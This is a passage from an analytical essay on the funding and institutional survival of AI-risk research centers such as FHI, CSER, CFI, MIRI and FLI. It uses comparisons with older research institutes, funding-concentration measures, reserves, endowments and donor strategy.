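Twenty-seven of the centers, or 82 percent, still existed, but more than 80 percent of these survivors had less money than before. Changes in funding ranged from a 90 percent cut to a tenfold increase. The survivors received an average of about $6 million a year, but a few very large centers raised that average, and the median was only $2 million. Two were down to one or two professors. Basic research was among the first things to suffer, because the companies that replaced some of NSF's money mostly wanted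 quick, practical results.

Williams and Lewis report that six centers disbanded, although their list shows that one, at MIT, merged into a successor that was still running. The directors blamed a lack of funding, universities that wanted fewer centers, a broken promise about royalties and a fall in industry support. All six belonged to the first four groups that NSF funded, between 1985 and 1988. Many of the early centers had spent their last years applying for another grant of the same kind, usually without success. NSF later required centers to write a plan for supporting themselves by their sixth year. The plans may have helped, but the older centers had also had more time to close.

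Centers did better if their university valued them and a core group of professors wanted to continue. This evidence comes mostly from the centers' directors, who had reasons to credit good leadership. The 82 percent figure is probably too optimistic for an AI-risk center. An engineering professor whose center loses its grant still has a university salary and can keep the center open in name with a few students, but a researcher paid entirely by the grant has to leave.

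Few think tanks are old enough for a study of long-term survival, though they may seem an even better comparison. More than 63 percent of those in one international directory were founded between 1990 and 2019, according to On Think Tanks' *Think tanks don't just happen* (2026).

### Measuring dependence on a few funders

Revenue concentration is the extent to which an institute's income depends on few sources. The usual measure, the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared shares of each source:

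H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An institute with a single funder scores 1. FHI's early funding was split 60/20/20 among three funders, so the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. An institute with three equal funders, as the Santa Fe Institute had for its first large grants, scores 0.33. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score. For FHI this is 2.3, so its third funder added less safety than an equal third funder would have.

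The score depends on what counts as one source. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) compares two organizations that each receive $100 from three sources. The first receives $1, $49 and $50, and the second receives $25, $25 and $50. If an analyst combines the first two sources, both organizations score 0.50. If the analyst counts all three separately, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.375. The researchers then tested several versions of the index on 103,701 nonprofits and found that combining sources often hid real relationships.

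RAND is an extreme case. Federal agencies provided up to 71 percent of its income in 2025. If the federal government is one source, and gifts, investments and other contracts are one source each, RAND scores about 0.54 and looks more concentrated than FHI. If the federal money came equally from five agencies, the score would fall to about 0.14. (The agencies are not really equal, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

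The lower score fits ordinary years, when the agencies' budgets change separately, and the higher one fits a crisis that affects them all. The National Academies' experience in 2025 falls between these cases. The National Research Council spent 27 percent less of NSF's money than in 2024 and 20 percent less of NASA's, but 10 percent more from the Department of Energy.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that each funder's support typically rises or falls by a fraction v in a year, and that c is the correlation between any two funders, which is 0 if their changes are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The typical swing in total income is then

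swing = v × √(H + (1 − H) × c)

The table assumes that each funder's support typically swings by 30 percent.

| Funders | H | Swing if unrelated (c = 0) | Swing if closely related (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| FHI's 60/20/20 split | 0.44 | 20% | 28% |
| Three equal | 0.33 | 17% | 28% |
| Ten equal | 0.10 | 9% | 27% |

Ten unrelated funders make an institute's income about three times as steady as one funder does, but there is little benefit if they all made their money in the same market or take advice from the same people. An AI-risk center should therefore ask what could make its donors stop giving at the same time before it looks for more donors.

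### Do several sources of income help?

Evidence from nonprofits in general favors diversified income, but only weakly. Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009) found that nonprofits had steadier income if they relied more equally on earnings, investments and contributions. The study used tax data on almost 300,000 organizations from 1991 to 2003, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. An organization's size mattered more than its mix of income.

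William Foster, a consultant to nonprofits, drew a different lesson from the same study. He pointed out that the first 5 or 10 percent of income from a second source brings most of the benefit. His own research found that 90 percent of the organizations that grew to $50 million a year got 90 percent of their money from one type of source. This suggests that a young institute should master one kind of fundraising before it tries another. But Foster studied organizations that had succeeded, and others may have relied on one source and closed.

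Diversification seems to help least in a general crisis, as the algebra implies. Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* followed 10,636 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. It compared each organization with itself over time and measured volatility as how far revenue strayed from its expected path. Before the 2008 recession, moving from one kind of income to a completely even mix lowered volatility by 0.156 percentage points, against an average of about 1 point. The study detected no benefit during the recession or in the three years after it.

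These numbers look small because Choi measured volatility on the logarithm of revenue. For a nonprofit that expects $10 million, the average deviation means receiving about $8.4 million or $11.9 million, and full diversification would bring revenue roughly $250,000 closer to the expected amount. When Choi counted only 2008 and 2009 as the recession, the estimate for diversification during the recession was a 0.108-point increase in volatility. Choi concludes that diversification raised volatility in those years, but the equation adds this estimate to the normal effect, a 0.156-point reduction, so diversification may still have reduced volatility by about 0.05 points.

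Other results conflict. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 organizations and finds that diversifying revenue harmed them. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* cautions that steadier income "should not be taken for granted". ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager statistically combined decades of such research in a 2019 meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, they call the findings "messy and conflicting" and the arguments on each side about even. A new source of revenue can make an institute more independent, but it requires staff with different skills, and existing donors may give less if they think the institute has plenty of money.

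Nearly all this research counts kinds of income, not individual funders. An institute with ten unrelated donors and no other income would score as completely concentrated, and FHI, with its three, probably would too. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether an AI-risk center should find more donors. They are more relevant to whether it should add investments or paid work to its gifts, and they suggest that doing so has a modest benefit in ordinary years.

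### How long a reserve lasts

Resources for the Future (RFF), a Washington institute that studies the economics of energy and the environment, had a reserve worth $56.2 million at the end of the 2025 financial year, according to its *Financial Reporting*. The reserve could cover about three and a half years of spending at the 2026 operating budget of $16.25 million, if the board is free to spend all of it.

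An institute rarely loses all its income at once, and what matters then is the yearly shortfall:

years = reserve ÷ yearly shortfall

If RFF lost half of its budget funding and cut nothing, the shortfall would be $8.1 million a year and the fund would last almost seven years, long enough to replace a major donor or shrink slowly as people leave. In normal years, RFF also uses earnings from the fund and income from its building to support its work. At a 5 percent payout, the fund would supply $2.8 million, about 17 percent of the budget. A large withdrawal in a crisis would reduce this income afterward.

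Cash alone does not seem to keep nonprofits open. In *Predicting Organizational Mortality*, Park, Shon and Lu found that nonprofits with stronger finances overall, including higher profits, were less likely to dissolve, but liquidity, the ability to pay bills due soon, made no such difference. This is plausible because an organization that loses money every year will eventually run out of cash. A reserve gives an institute time to find new income or cut costs, but only if the institute controls the money, which FHI did not.

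## What the older arrangements would have changed at AI-risk centers

FHI closed with much of its largest grant unspent, so a larger reserve would not have saved it. Other AI-risk centers have had enough freedom to work but too little secure money. An arrangement that would have saved one center might therefore not have helped another.

### The centers in 2025 and 2026

When Matthew Connelly, the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), left for Columbia University, the centre was twelve years old and could offer his successor only a one-year contract. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), that year would allow time to argue for a permanent post, which depended on the success of a new master's degree. The new director would also lead efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

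S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, came from the University of Helsinki to take the job in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The degree began that autumn, and the University of Cambridge has since opened applications for October 2027. CSER is hiring people to teach on it, but the university promised funds for only three years "in the first instance" in its *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025). The main threat to CSER has been its host's lack of a commitment to keep it, even though the host allows it to stay.

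The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also at Cambridge, opened in October 2016 on a ten-year, £10 million grant, which should have run out around October 2026. CFI does not appear to have announced a successor of similar size. It is looking for donors and company partners, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. In late 2025 it sought an executive director to work three days a week for one year. The duties listed in Cambridge's *Research professor and executive director* included fundraising, planning for long-term funding and a growing set of teaching programs.

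Teaching and smaller gifts seem to be replacing part of the grant. The University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Coordinator* offered a permanent job running CFI's degree programs. The university's *Research Fellow in AI, Climate, and Society* describes an 18-month research fellowship on data centers that depends on one donor connected to a Cambridge college.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how people can do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason. Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totaling £2.4 million for GPI's operating costs, enough to employ 16 people for two years at £75,000 a year each. GPI closed only 15 months after FHI, so its more conventional style did not keep it open much longer, though it may have closed for quite different reasons. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who worked at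 GPI, now has a university teaching post at CFI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*.

The two independent centers are better off because of very large gifts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has enough savings to operate for more than three years, largely thanks to Dustin Moskovitz and an anonymous donor. The main threat it faced was that donors might not keep funding it when it moved from research into policy work.

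The Future of Life Institute (FLI) faces a slower threat. Unless the fund from Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift is worth about a billion dollars, FLI will eventually have to spend less or find other donors.

### Seven arrangements and six centers

The table shows whether each arrangement would have countered each center's main threat. "Partly" means the arrangement would have given the center more time or protected some of its staff. The entries in GPI's column are based on a guess that it closed for lack of money.

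| Arrangement | FHI | CSER | CFI | GPI | MIRI | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Main threat* | *Oxford's freeze* | *No permanent place at Cambridge* | *End of its main grant* | *Perhaps money* | *Donors might not follow its new work* | *One gift running down* |
| Endowment | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a spending limit |
| Long contract or grant | No | Partly | Delayed it (had one) | Partly | Partly | Partly |
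| Several funders | No | No (had them) | Partly | Partly | Partly (had them) | Yes |
| External faculty | Partly | Partly | Partly (had them) | Partly | No | No |
| Own legal status | Yes | Partly | No | No | No (had it) | No (had it) |
| Reserve | No (had one, in effect) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes (had one) | Partly (has one) |
| Outside review | No (had one) | Partly | No | No | No (had one) | Partly |

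An arrangement is little help if a young center cannot get it or if it costs too much freedom or speed.

| Arrangement | Could a young center have had it? | Cost in freedom or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Rarely. FLI was seven years old when Buterin made his gift | About a third of the staff that the same money could support for ten years |
| Long contract or grant | Grants yes, from about 2015. Government contracts hardly at all | A client chooses most of the work. A grant has an end date |
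| Several funders | Yes, but many of them knew one another | Staff time for applications and reports |
| External faculty | Yes, cheaply | Less control over people's time, and their employers' interests |
| Own legal status | Yes, as MIRI did in 2000 and FLI in 2014 | Roughly a tenth of the budget for administration, and no university name |
| Reserve | Only with unrestricted gifts | Some work has to wait |
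| Outside review | Yes | Staff time, and reviewers who may prefer conventional work |

None of these arrangements helps every center. Separate legal status would have saved FHI from the freeze, but MIRI had that status and was still short of money. An endowment helps in more cases than any other arrangement, but it is also the hardest to get.

### Could FHI have started outside Oxford?

In 2005 an independent FHI would probably have had no money. James Martin was giving to the University of Oxford, and Nick Bostrom got a share because he already worked there. Outside the university, he would have needed his own donor for subjects most academics found ridiculous. MIRI found one in 2000, but it had a harder time getting academics to take it seriously. FHI was right to start at Oxford, but it should have had a way to leave once it had other funders.

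GPI had a funding arrangement that might have helped. Open Philanthropy's £2.4 million reached it through two bodies, Oxford and the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university. A center that keeps some of its money in an outside charity can, in principle, pay for a conference or hire contractors without asking its host. When FHI wanted software engineers for its COVID-19 forecasts, a charity like this could have employed them. Such an arrangement is much cheaper than becoming independent, but a university may resent it, and GPI closed despite having it.

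The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI, found another way to survive. Sandberg says FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it. The centre has become the Uehiro Oxford Institute, and a division of the university is choosing its next permanent director, according to the institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*. FHI could hardly have accepted a director chosen this way, since it had grown up around one man.

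Better management might also have been enough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in its early years, wrote in a comment on Sandberg's report that he had partly repaired its relations with the faculty, at least for a time. He thought Bostrom's handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh had done the job himself, so he may overrate how much a manager could have achieved. But if he is right, a capable deputy with real authority would have helped FHI more in 2015 than any of the seven arrangements except having its own legal status.

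External faculty would have softened the effect of the freeze because Oxford could not stop other universities from paying their own professors. FHI had a few such people, including the economist Robin Hanson, an outside research associate who later took over Overcoming Bias, a group blog FHI started in 2006, as his personal blog. But affiliates could not replace FHI's most distinctive staff, whom no other university would have hired for the same work.

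### Why the Cambridge centers teach

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had several funders almost from the start, but they did not give it a permanent place. A group of private sponsors first paid for a year of workshops, networking and grant writing. CSER's application to the European Research Council ranked highly but failed in the final round, according to its *CSER funding update new sponsors*. It later won backing from trusts and foundations. Such funders typically pay for a few years of work, and even ten of them together give a university no reason to create a permanent post.

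Endowing a single post would have been more realistic than endowing the whole center. In 2025, CSER sought an assistant professor at a salary of £47,389 to £59,966. If pension, taxes and office space brought the cost to £75,000 a year, the post would cost £225,000 for three years. Endowing it permanently would take about £1.9 million at a 4 percent payout, more than eight times as much. A rich founder such as Jaan Tallinn could perhaps have afforded that, but in 2012 CSER had no staff and badly needed money it could spend immediately.

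CSER and CFI have turned to teaching instead. Students bring fees, and a university that has admitted them needs someone to teach them. None of the three older institutes relied on this, although RAND has a graduate school. Teaching addresses the threat to CSER better than any of the seven arrangements because it gives Cambridge something it already values. It also means CSER would lose a lot by leaving, since an independent institute cannot normally award its own degrees.

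Teaching takes up researchers' time. CSER's new assistant professor has to design courses, supervise and examine students, help with admissions and share the administrative work. Ough notes that FHI's researchers had no duty to teach, and Bostrom saw this as one of FHI's main attractions. Richard Feynman would have preferred Cambridge's arrangement. Depending on students also gives a center a reason to keep its subject broad and respectable, because students choose a degree partly for the career that follows. Amadae works on nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, and the master's degree covers global risk in general. A donor who cares only about advanced AI gets less research on it from CSER than from a center of the same size with no students.

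### Would an endowment have suited CFI?

CFI's grant paid about £1 million a year, enough for 13 people at £75,000 each. If the Leverhulme Trust had given the same £10 million as an endowment, a 4 percent payout would have supported five people. CFI would still have those five after October 2026, but it would have done far less in the years when few universities studied the future of AI.

CFI could have compromised by spending half the grant and investing the rest. It could then have employed six or seven people for ten years. At a return of 3 percent after inflation, the other £5 million would have grown in that time to £6.7 million in 2016 prices, enough to support three or four people permanently. The trust would have needed to agree, and research funders usually want their money spent on research within the term of the grant. CFI was probably right to spend the whole grant, because three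 or four permanent people could have kept the centre open and applied for new grants but could not have done the work of thirteen.

The long grant also had the advantage of a known end date. A condition like the National Science Foundation's, which requires a survival plan by the sixth year, would have made CFI produce one by 2022, when it still had four years of funding left. CFI may well have planned early anyway, since it now has teaching posts and degree programs.

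CFI also shows how a network can lose a member. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) listed three partner groups, led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* lists only Imperial and Berkeley. FHI's closure is the obvious explanation for Oxford's absence, though Oxford may have left earlier. CFI carried on because the people at Oxford had never been on its payroll in Cambridge.

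### Reserves at MIRI and FLI

MIRI and FHI have had similar savings relative to their budgets. An anonymous commenter on Sandberg's report estimated that FHI had at least £10 million in 2020. If so, FHI could have paid 40 people for more than three years, about as long as MIRI can now pay its own staff. MIRI's board can choose to spend its money on a new team at any time, whereas FHI's money stayed in the university's accounts while its staff left.

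MIRI's ordinary fundraiser fell short of its target in 2025, but MIRI still had more than a year of savings in reserve, so it could wait for large donors to decide. An endowment would have made the waiting unnecessary, but drawing 4 percent a year to cover a budget of $8 million requires $200 million, far more than MIRI has ever had. The two gifts also left MIRI dependent on very few people. Moskovitz's fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so a center that counts him and Open Philanthropy as separate funders overestimates how many independent sources of money it has.

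FLI has come closest to having an endowment, but so far it has used the money more like a large reserve. A spending rule would change that, but it would also sharply reduce FLI's spending. If FLI's fund were worth $300 million, for example, a 4 percent payout would be $12 million a year, about a quarter of what it spent in 2025.

FLI could also make its fund last more than twice as long without laying anyone off, which few institutes could do. It would have to stop making grants to other charities, which account for 58 percent of its spending. The charities that rely on those grants would then lose funding. FLI has funded researchers at FHI and Berkeley, so other AI-risk centers could be among the first affected.

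### Long contracts and ministers

No government agency would have given FHI or MIRI a contract like the one RAND had in its early years. When RAND began, generals already needed its help. Officials now have urgent questions about AI, so a center could seek such a contract, but the experience of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a reason for caution.

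The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own board, but legal independence did not let it ignore a funder it could not replace. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned the institute that it could lose £100 million in public funding unless it did more for defense, according to BusinessCloud. The institute said it would expand its work on defense, national security, the environment and health. Its chief executive resigned. The institute also faced pressure from staff, who had taken complaints about its governance to the charity regulator, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

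A government contract would restrict MIRI the most. MIRI argues that AI development should stop, and few governments would fund that argument while they are trying to attract AI companies. CSER could more easily use government contracts for its work on pandemics or disaster planning, but that would shift its focus further from AI.

### What outside review could and could not do

A review helps a center survive only if the people who read it want the center to continue. Oxford reviewed FHI's position in the university before the scandal over Bostrom's old email, according to a contributor to the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* who was consulted for the review. The review considered various options, but FHI still closed.

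MIRI fared no better in the short run. After reviewing its research, Open Philanthropy gave it much less than it had first considered giving. A center therefore cannot count on an honest review to bring in money.

The better reason for a review is to improve the research. Sandberg thinks that FHI's main intellectual weakness was a shared view of the world and the future that needed "more constant challenge". FHI constantly brought in visitors, but many of them came because they already found its view convincing. Critics from other fields might have noticed problems that sympathetic visitors missed, which could have improved FHI's work even if the institute had still closed when it did.

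### Open Philanthropy's terms

Open Philanthropy has funded FHI, GPI, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so its terms have mattered nearly as much as the centers' own choices. Its grants to them paid for work rather than endowments. Berkeley received five years of funding, MIRI's 2016 grant was a single payment, and GPI's went toward operating costs. These individual decisions may not reflect a general policy, but they are consistent with a funder that likes to review its grants every few years.

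A funder's standards can change while a center depends on its grants. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants. Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford that one of its grants had helped buy, was among the projects that no longer met it. Max Daniel explained that the venue's past events would have comfortably justified its running costs by the old standard but clearly did not by the new one. A center can therefore lose its funding even if its work is as good as before, and owning a building does not protect it if someone else pays the running costs.

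Funders cannot take back an endowment, so centers want them, and a funder that expects to find something better to support has good reason to avoid them. A long grant with a fixed schedule is a reasonable compromise, and Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term and less restricted funding is worth more than "big funding". FHI's £13.3 million would have supported about 18 people for ten years. A team of that size would have been closer to what the faculty's small office could handle than a rapid expansion to 40, though the freeze would have hurt the smaller team too.

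A funder can also limit its share of a center's budget, which forces the center to find other funders. This makes the center safer but can keep it very small. Before 2017, FHI received less than £400,000 a year from its main funders. If Open Philanthropy had insisted on paying no more than half of FHI's budget, and the other funders had given no more than before, the budget would have stayed below £800,000, enough for about ten people. To grow further, FHI would have had to persuade donors who were much less interested in its subject. For a young center, it might be better to start the cap after five years, once the center has some results to show other donors.

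### Should an AI-risk center try to last?

In a report on FHI, Sandberg takes comfort that the institute "did not live past its time". In more personal remarks reproduced on the same page, Sandberg writes that FHI "did close before its time". The two statements are compatible, since an institute can close too early without having outlived its usefulness. Sandberg also passes on a friend's suggestion that people should close every organization after 20 years and recreate it if it is still useful.

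Judging by the older institutes, that limit could prevent valuable work. It would have closed the Institute for Advanced Study in 1950, a year before its computer was doing calculations, and RAND in 1968, before the Health Insurance Experiment. Someone might have recreated them, but a new RAND would have had to win back its clients and hire more than a thousand people. The limit would have closed the Santa Fe Institute in 2004, when its original economics program ended, so starting again there might have been less disruptive.

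A stronger argument against longevity is that other organizations can carry on a center's work. Carrick Flynn, who helped run FHI, wrote in response to Sandberg's report that dozens of organizations now carry on FHI's work and that its mission "is safe now". Flynn added that FHI was once nearly alone and its ideas could have died with it. On this view, a center's survival matters most while only one or two organizations work in its field. FHI passed that point years before it closed, and Sandberg would rather have many organizations that criticize one another than one permanent institute. The argument is weakened by the fact that many of the successors share donors, so one bad year for funding could hurt them together.

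The other argument is that if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect, a center that saves its money for the 2040s may find that human researchers have little left to contribute by then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial and deliberate slowdown. The group's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

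A donor can put rough numbers on the choice. The £75 million that would employ 40 people permanently could instead employ 117 for ten years. Suppose that the work matters only in one critical year, that all researchers are equally useful, and that nobody raises more money later. Let p be the chance that the critical year falls in the first ten. The ten-year center has an average of 117p people at work when it counts, and the permanent center always has 40. The ten-year center is better if

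117p > 40, or p > 34 percent

The answer changes if researchers improve with experience. If the permanent center's researchers become twice as useful after the first ten years, the center is worth 40p + 80(1 − p), and p has to exceed 51 percent. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast should put p well above that. Someone who trusts it less might not, and the forecast has changed a lot. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

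Short forecasts, however, favor existing centers over new ones. The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk came together in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. A donor who expects the critical year to be 2027 cannot wait three years for staff, so only an existing center would be useful. The argument for spending quickly therefore also supports having kept some centers open until now.

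An existing center can respond quickly in an emergency, as FHI did in 2020. Its biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus early and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. Its forecasting project reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. FHI could do this within weeks because its researchers already knew one another and had thought about pandemics for years.

Independent experts are also hardest to replace when events move fast. AI companies know more about their own systems than any outside center, but they have a stake in what governments decide. Officials with a week to make a decision will ask people they already know and trust, and a center cannot earn that trust in a week. It has to be there when the question comes up, with staff who are free to give an unwelcome answer, though it need not be permanent.

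A donor who expects a crisis soon would therefore do best to give unrestricted money to an existing center that can spend it within two or three years. MIRI's board could authorize the spending on its own. CSER would need Cambridge to approve each new job, and if approval took as long as it did at Oxford, the time for the most urgent work could pass before the new staff started.
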